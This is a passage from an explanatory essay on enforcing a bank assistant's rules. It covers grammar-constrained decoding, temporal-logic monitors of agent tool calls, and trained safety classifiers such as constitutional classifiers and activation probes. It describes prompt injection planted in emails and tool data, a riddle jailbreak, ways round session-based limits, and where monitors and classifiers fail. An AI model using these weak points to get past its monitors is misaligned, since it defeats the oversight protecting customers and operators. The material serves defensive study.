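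Later methods try to avoid the long learning period. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) discards invalid attempts, as simple retrying does, but records dead ends and avoids them afterward. This keeps the probabilities exact. In a small trial by Özgü and colleagues, it still rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts. Their own method, SHIM, estimates *c* with a small model that takes as input the parser's state, the lexer's state and the candidate token. On 14 grammars, SHIM's two full versions came four to five times closer to the correct probabilities than masking did, and the simpler one averaged 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. But SHIM first needs 1,000 sample outputs for each grammar, so it suits a fixed format better than a payee list that differs for every customer.

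*GrammarRL* (2026) instead adapts the model to the grammar using reinforcement learning. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved constrained outputs by 9.8 points on average without slowing generation.

### Whether a required format makes answers worse

A grammar could also harm the model's reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats may hinder reasoning, though they can improve classification by ruling out stray answers. Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, on the website of dottxt, the company behind Outlines. According to Geng and colleagues, Kurt blamed poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues used his prompts to test a small Llama model on three reasoning tasks. With Guidance, its accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics problems and by about three points on each of the other two.

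*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. On mathematics, science and logic questions, six open-weight models lost an average of 3.9 points when the prompt asked for a format, and a further 1.6 when masking enforced it. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing from the request. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when the researchers enforced an XML grammar, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

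By contrast, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models in *Constrained Decoding* and found that masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from grammars that also ruled out impossible answers, for instance by requiring exactly four letters. The paper also proves that masking can't lower the chance of a correct final answer if the grammar permits that answer and the reasoning before it is unchanged. The plumber's case is consistent with this, since ASK keeps its 10% and all of Bob Hughes's probability goes to Bob Hale. An invalid answer and a wrong one both score zero in a benchmark, but the wrong one here costs the bank's customer the amount of the plumber's bill.

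Differences in scoring probably explain some of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if software can't extract it in the required format, while Lee and colleagues try to recover correct answers from malformed outputs, which leaves less for masking to improve. The effect also varies by model, and not consistently across studies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that enforcing a grammar lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3, although Llama-3.1-8B improved in Geng and colleagues' tests. A bank would have to test its own combination of model, prompt and schema.

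The clearest danger is a format that makes the model answer before it can reason. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini, an older model, had to answer hard mathematics problems through a function call, and its accuracy fell to 10%. The model put its answer in the arguments without working through the problem first. A transfer request is also a function call, so the bank should let the model work out which Bob the customer means before the grammar constrains its output.

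Several methods let the model reason freely and constrain only part of what it writes. *CRANE* (2025) applies the grammar only between two markers in the text. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model reason until it produces a trigger token. In their later experiments, this method added fewer than 15 tokens. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call. Compared with a single formatted answer, this raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average but roughly doubled the number of tokens. In each case the reasoning is free text again, so the bank must either hide it from the customer or check it another way.

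## The case for formal specifications of actions and their history

Patterns and grammars can enforce R2, the ban on paying unapproved payees, only if other software keeps the list of approvals. A formal specification can refer to earlier events directly, so the rule itself determines which approvals count.

Supporters of this approach argue that harm often comes from a sequence of steps that would each be fine alone. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transfer can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* gives the example of a healthcare agent that may read patient records and may send messages to outside systems, but may not send a message once it has read a record. A monitor that checked each call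 separately would have to either ban all such messages or allow them all.

Supporters also want each rule to have exactly one meaning. The English wording of R2 leaves open whether an approval lasts forever and whether removing a payee cancels it, so two compliance officers or two language models could read it differently. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* calls natural language "too ambiguous for security-critical infrastructure" and general-purpose programming languages too difficult to analyse.

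### Statements about order in time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of events. For each event, a labeller determines which basic facts are true, such as *pay* (the assistant sends money to Bob) or *approve* (the customer approves Bob). LTL combines these facts using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and it adds operators for time:

| Operator | Name | True at the current event if |
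|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | φ is true at the next event |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later event |
| □φ | always | φ is true now and at every later event |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every event before that |

Alamdari and colleagues take "next" and "until" as basic and define "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) from them. For example, they define □φ as ¬◇¬φ, which means that φ is never false.

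R2 for Bob might seem to be "no payment until approval", or ¬pay U approve. But U also requires the approval to happen eventually, and the customer may never approve Bob. The bank needs a weaker operator, usually written W, which also allows the second part never to happen: φ W ψ is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ □φ. The rule is then:

`N = ¬pay W approve`

LTL defines truth over infinite sequences, but a monitor has only the events so far, so it returns one of three verdicts. A formula is satisfied if every possible continuation would make it true, violated if none would, and undecided otherwise. *N* starts out undecided. It becomes permanently satisfied if the customer approves Bob before any payment, and permanently violated if the payment comes first. The bank can safely let actions through while the verdict is undecided because R2 is a safety property. According to a theorem by the computer scientist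 Fred Schneider, safety properties are the only kind of rule that a monitor can enforce just by halting a program.

### Rewriting the rule after each event

*N* has a flaw. A single approval satisfies it forever, so the assistant could still pay Bob after the customer had removed him. To fix this, the bank adds a second part, which makes *N* apply again after every removal:

`K = □(remove → ○N)`

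The full rule is *N* ∧ *K*. Alamdari and colleagues check such formulas by progression, which rewrites the formula after each event so that it describes only what must be true from then on. The main rules, where `prg` stands for the rewritten formula, are:

```
prg(fact)   = True if the fact is true of this event, otherwise False
prg(¬φ)     = ¬prg(φ)
prg(φ ∧ ψ)  = prg(φ) ∧ prg(ψ)        (and likewise for ∨)
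prg(○φ)     = φ
prg(□φ)     = prg(φ) ∧ □φ
prg(φ W ψ)  = prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ W ψ))
```

Suppose the customer approves Bob, the assistant pays him, the customer removes him, and the assistant then tries to pay him again.

| Event | Formula before | Formula after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *approve* | N ∧ K | K | undecided |
| 2. *pay* | K | K | undecided |
| 3. *remove* | K | N ∧ K | undecided |
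| 4. *pay* | N ∧ K | False | violated |

At event 1, *approve* is true, so *N* becomes True and drops out. *K* stays the same because nobody has removed Bob. The first payment changes nothing. At event 3, *remove* is true, so *K* becomes (True → N) ∧ K, which simplifies to *N* ∧ *K*. At event 4, *approve* is false and *pay* is true, so *N* becomes False ∨ (False ∧ N), which is False, making the whole formula False.

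The monitor would allow one payment call and block the other even if the two were identical. It has to do the calculation before the payment goes out. If the result is False, it blocks the payment and keeps the previous formula, so the customer can approve Bob again and retry.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that with perfect labels, a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is always correct. But progression sometimes returns "undecided" when the outcome is already certain. For example, if one rule requires the assistant to eventually send a reminder and another bans reminders, no continuation can satisfy both, but progression won't detect the conflict until the assistant sends a reminder. Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that such cases are rare in real specifications. R2 doesn't have this problem because a forbidden payment always turns *N* into False.

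An automaton could enforce the same rule, and most monitors of this kind use one. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because it keeps each rule separate and readable and lets a company add or remove rules without rebuilding anything. Their monitor also records every event that changed the formula. For the blocked payment, it would list events 1, 3 and 4, which is enough to explain the refusal to the customer.

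### Any payee, and time limits

The basic facts in LTL have no parts, so *pay* can't take a payee as an argument. The bank would need a separate formula for each of the 100 trillion possible payees. First-order temporal logic solves this by letting a rule range over data:

`always, for every payee p:  pay(p) → (¬remove(p) SINCE approve(p))`

"φ SINCE ψ" means that ψ was true at some point and φ has been true at every event since. So the assistant may pay someone only if the customer has approved that payee and hasn't removed them since. This single rule covers everything in *N* ∧ *K* for all payees.

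Kekatos and colleagues use MonPoly, a program that monitors rules like this one. It searches for violations, which are payees for whom *pay* is true and the condition after the arrow is false. A payment has only one payee, so there is little to search, and the monitor has to store only the list of currently approved payees. The bank's other software had to keep the same list for a pattern or a grammar, but now the formula determines who is on it.

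Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds time limits. The condition `ONCE[0,24] approve(p)` is true if the customer approved the payee within the last 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues tested a similar rule, which allows an agent to export data only with recent consent. In their log, the user consents at hours 0 and 50, and the agent exports data at hours 12, 48 and 60. MonPoly flagged only the export at hour 48, when the consent was two days old. The researchers wrote this log themselves, so the test shows what the language can express but doesn't measure how often such violations happen.

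A bank may also want to limit how often something happens, for instance to three transfers in any six hours. Basic LTL can't state this because it has no clock. It can ban a fourth transfer by forbidding any sequence of four, but it can't exempt transfers that are days apart. MonPoly has a counting operator for such rules, which Kekatos and colleagues used to limit a device to two operations in any six hours. MonPoly flagged a third operation at hour 5 but none of the later ones, which were further apart. A limit on the total amount sent needs a sum instead of a count.

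Speed is unlikely to be a problem. On the researchers' logs, MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second and used at most 14 megabytes of memory.

### Rules about a single tool call

Most rule languages for agents are simpler. Their rules check the current tool call with little or no reference to earlier ones. Supporters of these languages can reasonably argue that this makes the rules easier to verify.

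For example, a rule in Cedar, AWS's open-source permissions language, permits or forbids an action for certain users under certain conditions. Cedar denies every request by default, and one matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules (AWS, *Understanding Cedar policies*). Developers can apply these rules to the tool calls of agents on AWS's AgentCore platform, a feature that became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

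Cedar deliberately excludes loops and any memory of past requests. Every check therefore finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the input, and software can prove facts about the policies. *Cedar* (2024) describes a translation of the language into logic that is precise enough to check, for example, that rewriting a set of policies hasn't changed anyone's permissions.

AWS gives an example where such a proof would help. A shop's agent may give bulk discounts, except on limited-edition products. Somebody adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. The analysis shows that the new policy is more permissive. It can also find a rule that nobody could satisfy, such as one requiring a customer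 to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers.

However, the analysis can examine only the written policy. AWS's introduction to Cedar says refunds must be "limited to $500 or less", but its sample rule allows only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The rule is unambiguous and Cedar would enforce it every time, but it doesn't quite match the requirement.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rules simple but lets them change as the agent works. Each rule allows or forbids a tool call depending on its arguments, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request. For example, if the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice, the rules may at first let the agent only search for that email. If the email asks for a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service,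 the model then proposes rules that allow this too.

An attacker could exploit these updates by planting instructions in an email. Progent therefore passes each proposed update to a solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a tool call that the new rules would allow and the old ones wouldn't. If there is none, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, a person or a setting chosen in advance determines whether it takes effect.

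Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. With a simulated user who approved every update to the rules, Progent cut the attacks' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent remained about as useful. The initial rules, without updates, cut the rate to 2.5%. So rules about single calls can stop many attacks if they are specific to the task. But they can't stop an attack that uses only the calls the task needs, and Progent doesn't check text replies.

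AgentSpec, the language that Wang and colleagues used for the transfer to Bob, is harder to classify. The conditions in its rules are functions that developers write in ordinary code. Such a function could search the whole history, but then the rule's meaning depends on that code, and another company would have to write its own. Kekatos and colleagues argue that this makes rules difficult to audit and reuse. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a simulated household robot, hand-written rules prevented all the hazardous actions, though the robot completed slightly fewer safe tasks (54.3%, down from 58.6%). The researchers wrote the rules for the hazards in the benchmark, so the rules might not prevent a hazard they hadn't anticipated.

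Any of these languages could enforce R2, but the history would be in a different place for each one. The table includes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar.

| Language | How the bank could enforce R2 |
|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A developer writes a function that looks up whether the customer has approved the payee. |
| Progent | The rules list the approved payees, and adding one requires the customer's approval. |
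| Cedar | The bank's software attaches the list of approved payees to each request. |
| Dogwood | The rule requires a matching approval, or a lookup that confirms one, earlier in the session. |
| MFOTL | The formula defines what counts as approval, and the monitor keeps the list. |

### Adding history to a commercial product

AWS has since added history to its product through Dogwood. AWS's *Temporal policies* includes a rule that lets an agent sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the previous hour. Dogwood can also count events or add up amounts over a period. InfoQ (2026) reports that Dogwood's operators are shorthand for formulas in a part of MFOTL. Before each decision, an interpreter evaluates the formula against the recorded events and passes the result to Cedar, which still decides one request at a time.

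AWS's product is more limited than the logic, as it allows three temporal operators per policy and a window of at most 24 hours, and a rule can refer only to events in the current session. If the customer approved Bob last week, a rule can't refer to that approval. The bank could instead have the assistant look up Bob's status during the session, with a rule that permits the transfer only if the lookup returned "approved".

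Sessions also affect limits on repeated actions. The application that calls AWS's service chooses the session's identifier, and a new identifier starts a new count. If each new chat gets a new identifier, a customer can exceed a limit of three transfers per session by opening another chat. AWS suggests using one stable identifier per user for limits that should apply across conversations.

Even a correctly scoped limit can fail if it counts the wrong event. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has completed. A rule that adds up completed transfers gets zero all three times, so a $5,000 limit wouldn't stop any of them. The rule should add up the requests instead. Dogwood would give either version an exact meaning, but the bank has to work out which one it needs.

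### Testing formal rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues carried out the most direct test of temporal logic on agents so far. They divide policies into four classes:

| Class | What the verdict depends on | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The current call alone | No payment above £5,000 |
| Relational history-dependent | Data from earlier events | R2 |
| Metric history-dependent | How long ago earlier events happened | No payment more than 24 hours after approval |
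| Content-semantic | The meaning of free text | R3, the ban on personalised investment advice |

The researchers checked the recorded runs that come with existing benchmarks against formal rules, without running any agents themselves. They began with five generic rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring a device. Software assigned tools to these types by searching the tools' names for words such as "delete" or "transfer".

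On AgentDojo's runs with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks. In about half of all successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough to help prevent it. The rules also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark in which each attack is a chain of innocent-looking calls that ends in a harmful one. MonPoly and two other monitoring programs flagged exactly the same STAC attacks, so a bug in one program is unlikely to explain the result.

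However, the rules also flagged 29.3% of the 123 AgentDojo runs in which nobody attacked the agent. The rate was 79.2% in the banking tasks, because a banking assistant's job involves moving money. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the generic rules could select runs for a person to review but shouldn't block anything on their own. They also acknowledge that simple keyword rules would have reached the same verdicts.

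This is because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. A generic rule fires if an action is risky and nobody has approved it. Without approvals, the second condition is always true, so the rule fires on every risky action and amounts to a search for words in tool names.

AgentDojo could hardly have recorded any approvals, because the user sends only one message per run, which states the task. To approve a payment, the user would need another turn after the agent proposes it. STAC's users do have several turns, but the user gave permission before the harmful step in only three of the 483 attacks.

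Some recordings of agents do include the user's permission. Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench, which simulates customer service and requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user clearly gave permission before such a change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would catch. None of the three attack benchmarks in the study records times, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test time limits. A bank would have data on both permission and timing, because its app already records when a customer approved a payee.

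The project also ran into an old problem with patterns, although its formulas were correct. The list of words that counted as approval originally included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched the last three letters of "Slack". Whenever an agent invited a user to Slack or removed one, the monitor recorded an approval and stopped checking the rest of the run. The monitor also misclassified lookup tools, counting a tool that only retrieves past transactions as one that moves money. Fixing both problems raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

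### What payee history added

Some recordings did contain useful history. In the banking tasks, the agent often looked up past transactions before paying anyone. The researchers could therefore replace "no transfer without approval" with a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee hasn't already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data.

| Rule for transfers, banking tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
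|---|---|---|
| Generic | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| With payee history | 70.0% | 24.0% |

There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so five runs account for the improvement from 44.0% to 24.0%. But the effect also appeared with other models. In 700 harmless runs, the payee-history rule cleared 75 that the generic rule had flagged, and it can't flag any that the generic rule would pass. It also missed about 53 more of the 576 successful attacks than the generic rule did. A similar rule for email, which flags recipients who aren't in the user's contacts or calendar, reduced flags on harmless runs from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

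A false-positive rate of 24% would still be high for a bank. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 payment sessions are successful attacks. The rule would flag about 7 of them, along with roughly 2,400 harmless sessions. But "harmless" in AgentDojo means only that nobody attacked the agent. R2 still requires approval when a customer pays a new plumber, even though there is no attack. If the monitor asks the customer instead of blocking the payment, the bank would want at least some of those 2,400 flags.

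These results aren't comparable with Progent's 1.0%. Shi and colleagues ran live agents and measured how many attacks succeeded, while Kekatos and colleagues counted flags on old recordings, in which a blocked agent could not try something else. Progent's rules were also specific to each user's request. A fairer test would run both systems on the same live agent, with a user who can approve payments.

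Any rule about history fails if an attacker can forge the record. Kekatos and colleagues closed the gap they tested by trusting a payee only if the payee's details came from a lookup the agent had actually made.

### Harm in the meaning of a message

The generic rules did much worse on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. They flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than flagging records at random. Most of the unsafe records involve harms such as leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, which depend on what the text means, so the sequence of actions can look ordinary.

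More specific rules would catch some of the others. In one record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five generic rules covers granting access, but MonPoly flagged the record once the researchers added a rule requiring consent for permanent access.

No such addition would be enough for R3. A monitor of actions treats a reply that recommends a fund and a reply that gives a branch's opening hours alike, as messages to the customer. The bank could write a temporal rule that forbids the assistant to send any message labelled *advice*, or to send one before a qualified adviser has joined the chat. The formula would be short and exact, but a labeller, perhaps another language model, would first have to decide whether "people like you tend to buy this product" counts as *advice*.

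## The case for classifiers trained on examples

A compliance officer who reads "customers in your position often choose this fund" will probably recognise a breach of R3, the ban on personalised investment advice, but would struggle to write a rule that covers every such sentence. Supporters of trained classifiers argue that if people recognise violations more reliably than they define them, the bank should collect their judgements and fit a model to them.

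A classifier can also catch wordings that nobody listed. Most current classifiers are built from language models, which already represent phrases with similar meanings in similar ways. Training on examples that contain "people like you" therefore also helps the classifier detect "customers in your position".

### Labels, weights and a threshold

Training starts with replies labelled 1 (forbidden) or 0 (permitted). The classifier computes a number *z*, called a logit, for each reply. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), turns the logit into a score *p* between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce a penalty called binary cross-entropy:

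```
penalty = −ln p         if the reply is forbidden
penalty = −ln(1 − p)    if the reply is permitted
```

A forbidden reply that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. After training, the operator picks a threshold, and the monitor blocks every reply that scores above it. Here are some invented scores for R3:

| Reply | Label | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
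|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This fund would suit you, as you retire soon." | forbidden | 0.93 | blocked | blocked |
| "You should invest only what you can afford to lose." | permitted | 0.66 | blocked | passed |
| "People like you tend to buy this product." | forbidden | 0.58 | blocked | passed |
| "Fraudsters target people like you." | permitted | 0.12 | passed | passed |

No threshold gets all four right, because the general warning scores higher than the implicit recommendation. Only retraining could fix that.

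A trained classifier flags replies that score above a threshold, so the policy it enforces depends on the labels, the weights and the threshold together. That policy can differ a lot from what anyone intended. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open classifier for prompts, describes an early version whose developers had translated only the harmful training examples into other languages, including Chinese. That version flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty, although nobody had written a rule against Chinese. The developers fixed the problem by translating harmless examples too.

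Even when the labels are correct, the policy a classifier enforces also depends on the mix of training examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples was enough to change the verdict on borderline cases.

### From a written constitution to training data

A bank might have to search a great many old replies to find a few hundred breaches of R3. For some policies, such as a ban on helping people make chemical weapons, nobody would want to collect real examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates examples instead.

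The researchers begin with a constitution, which here means two lists written in ordinary English, one of harmful categories, such as producing any chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and one of harmless categories, such as explaining the chemistry of cooking. A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes queries for the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any remaining refusals. Software makes variants of the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and each variant keeps its original label. Finally, the researchers add ordinary harmless text from contractors and train the classifiers on all of the data.

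The bank could do the same for R3. Its forbidden list might include "presents a particular investment as suitable for this customer", following the FCA. Its permitted list might include explaining how shares differ from bonds, warning about losses and telling customers what they already own. Unlike an AWS topic definition, a constitution can list exceptions separately.

This changes the original argument somewhat. The compliance officer now writes categories instead of judging replies one by one, and a model decides what a reply in each category looks like. If the model writes a harmless reply for a forbidden category, the classifier learns from a wrong label. So the bank would want its own officers to label at least a sample of the replies.

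Examples near the boundary are the most useful, but also the most likely to be mislabeled. Sharma and colleagues dropped one data source, model-written attacks, from their later classifiers because its "benign" examples were too similar to the harmful categories. By contrast, HaloGuard's developers deliberately made 47.9% of their 1.26 million examples harmless but close to a boundary. They wrote many of these as pairs that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, such as a request for help with arson and a question about investigating it. They also check that the harmless half contains no usable instructions. For R3, the bank could pair "people like you tend to buy this product" with "fraudsters target people like you", so that "people like you" no longer predicts the label.

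The choice of pair affects what a classifier learns. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the example of "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This pair teaches a classifier that "make" is harmless, but "bomb" appears only in the unsafe example, so the classifier might flag a history question about bombs.

### Scoring an unfinished reply

To check replies as they appear, Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to give a score after every token. Each score estimates whether the complete output will be harmful. Let *y* be the label of the complete output, *T* its length in tokens and *p*ₖ the score after *k* tokens. The loss for one example is:

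```
loss = λ · L_next + Σ (k = 1 to T) L_BCE(y, p_k)
```

L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy penalty from above, summed over every position. L_next is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. It limits how far the classifier moves from normal language modelling as it fits the labels, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The system stops a reply as soon as the score exceeds the threshold, even if later scores would have been lower. With a threshold of 0.6 and scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the reply stops at the second token. The highest score so far therefore determines whether a reply is stopped, but training on it alone can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues start by training on each token's own score and gradually switch, over the first three-quarters of training, to the highest score so far.

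The customer still sees any text sent before the classifier stops a reply. Out of 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, 117 had already revealed harmful information when the output classifier stopped them. A bank that can't accept this for R3 could hold back each reply until it is complete, but customers would have to wait.

The Qwen team labelled individual tokens instead. For each response already marked unsafe, they had several models continue it from each point. They marked the unsafe part as starting at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text so far to be unsafe. Their streaming classifier flags a response only after two suspicious tokens in a row. In about 86% of 813 responses, the first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the problem.

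Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. For example, the system could wrongly flag no more than 5% of single-message queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The constitution doesn't determine these limits, so another company could use the same categories and weights, set a limit of 1%, and enforce a different policy.

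### What the harmless categories do

Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless list, keeping the ordinary harmless text from contractors, and found that including the examples from the list improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. The threshold probably explains why harmless examples help to catch harmful requests. A classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions high scores needs a high threshold to stay within its limits on false positives, and more harmful content then passes. Better harmless examples lower those scores, so the threshold can be lowered too.

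The researchers also divided the list into harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry. Removing any of these groups made the classifiers worse, especially the one for outputs. The last group includes phishing and Ponzi schemes, which count as "harmless" here because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons. A bank that adopted it would need another safeguard to stop its assistant from designing a Ponzi scheme.

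False positives were much more common on difficult chemistry questions. In a sample of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material, and larger classifiers did make fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. The harmless list may also have contributed, since most of its chemistry categories cover everyday products, industry and school lessons.

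An R3 classifier could have the same problem. Suppose 200 of the bank's 9,900 permitted replies in a day discuss investments, and the classifier wrongly blocks 26% of those and 0.4% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate would be only about 0.9%, even though customers asking legitimate questions about investments would lose about one answer in four. The bank should measure false positives separately for the topics closest to the rule.

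How well a classifier works also depends on the model it is trained from. Sharma and colleagues compared a model with only its initial training on text, the same model after training to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a version further trained to be helpful even when this caused harm. The model with only initial training made the best classifier. The researchers suggest that the helpful, honest and harmless model had already learned a broader idea of harm, for example by treating all discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicted with the constitution's narrower definition. Similarly, a chatbot that has learned to send every question about money to a financial adviser may be a poor starting point for a classifier that should let customers read about bonds.

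### Judging a reply together with its prompt

The output classifier in Sharma and colleagues' system received only the reply, which limits the policies it can express. Such a classifier must give "Yes" the same verdict after any question, so it will sometimes be wrong under R3, however good the training data.

Attackers can exploit the same limitation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the example of a prompt that sets a riddle about "winter's breath", made from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The answer explains how to make hydrochloric acid, but read without the prompt, it could pass for poetry. A separate input classifier may not catch the attack, because the prompt can look harmless too.

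Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then scores the prompt and reply together as the reply is generated. An output-only classifier enforces forbidden strings, while an exchange classifier enforces forbidden pairs of prompt and reply, so it can permit "Yes" as a reply to one prompt and forbid it as a reply to another. The researchers used their existing input classifier for this, with no special training. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

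This suits R3 well, but the exchange may still leave out relevant facts. For example, if the bank asked about the customer's finances in a branch last year, the bank would have to add the answers to the classifier's input. Enforcing R2, the ban on paying unapproved payees, still requires a record of approvals.

### A cheap first stage

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. Since the first stage escalates exchanges instead of refusing them, its threshold can be low and its false positives only use some computing time. In a month-long trial on real traffic, in which Anthropic recorded the verdicts without acting on them, the final system escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, the bank's 10,000 daily replies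 would lead to about 550 escalations and 5 refusals. But the second stage checks only what the first escalates, so it can't catch violations that the first misses.

The first stage in that system is a linear probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies the sigmoid function. The chatbot has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. But a new chatbot has different activations and needs a new probe. A bank that rents its model would also need the provider to run the probe.

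Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's logits over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token does not stop a reply. They also change the loss because the same unfinished text can have different labels in different replies. Suppose two training replies begin "Since you retire in two years," and one continues "this fund would suit you" while the other continues "you may want to speak to an adviser." The opening is labelled 1 in the first reply and 0 in the second. The ordinary loss is lowest if the probe gives the opening a score of 0.5, although it contains no advice.

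The new loss multiplies the penalty at each position by a weight based on the averaged logit there:

```
weight at position t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^(z_s) over all positions s)
```

If the logits are −4 in the opening and 3 in the recommendation, each position in the recommendation gets e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of one in the opening. The probe can therefore score the opening low with almost no penalty. In a permitted reply, a high score anywhere gets a large weight and a severe penalty, which is appropriate because a single high score could stop the whole reply.

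On recorded jailbreaks, the probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from a small Claude model, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their logits for escalated exchanges, giving 55% of the weight to the probe.

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. One cause is that a probe that averages its logits over the whole text gives a short passage less weight in a longer text. Suppose a 20-token recommendation gets 5 per token and everything else gets −1. In a 50-token reply the average is 1.4, a score of 0.80. In a 1,000-token reply it is −0.88, a score of 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank would block the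 recommendation in the short reply and pass it in the long one, even though length is not part of R3. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe uses the highest average over any ten-token window.

Kramár and colleagues' cascade has two thresholds. It passes prompts that score low, blocks those that score high, and sends only those in between to a language model. This avoids running the language model on obvious cases, but it also means the cascade blocks high-scoring prompts without review by a better model. To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of error rates, giving the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic.

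### Classifiers with ready-made categories

A bank could download an open classifier instead of training its own, but that classifier would enforce its developer's policy, not the bank's. One such classifier, Qwen3Guard, has eight categories for outputs, including violence, copyright and personal information, but none covers investment advice.

It does let operators choose how strict to be. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a "controversial" label for content that reasonable policies might treat differently, which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To create this label, the Qwen team trained models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and marked the cases on which the models disagreed. The table shows the largest version's F1 scores on two benchmarks of prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct.

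| Benchmark | F1, strict mode | F1, loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |

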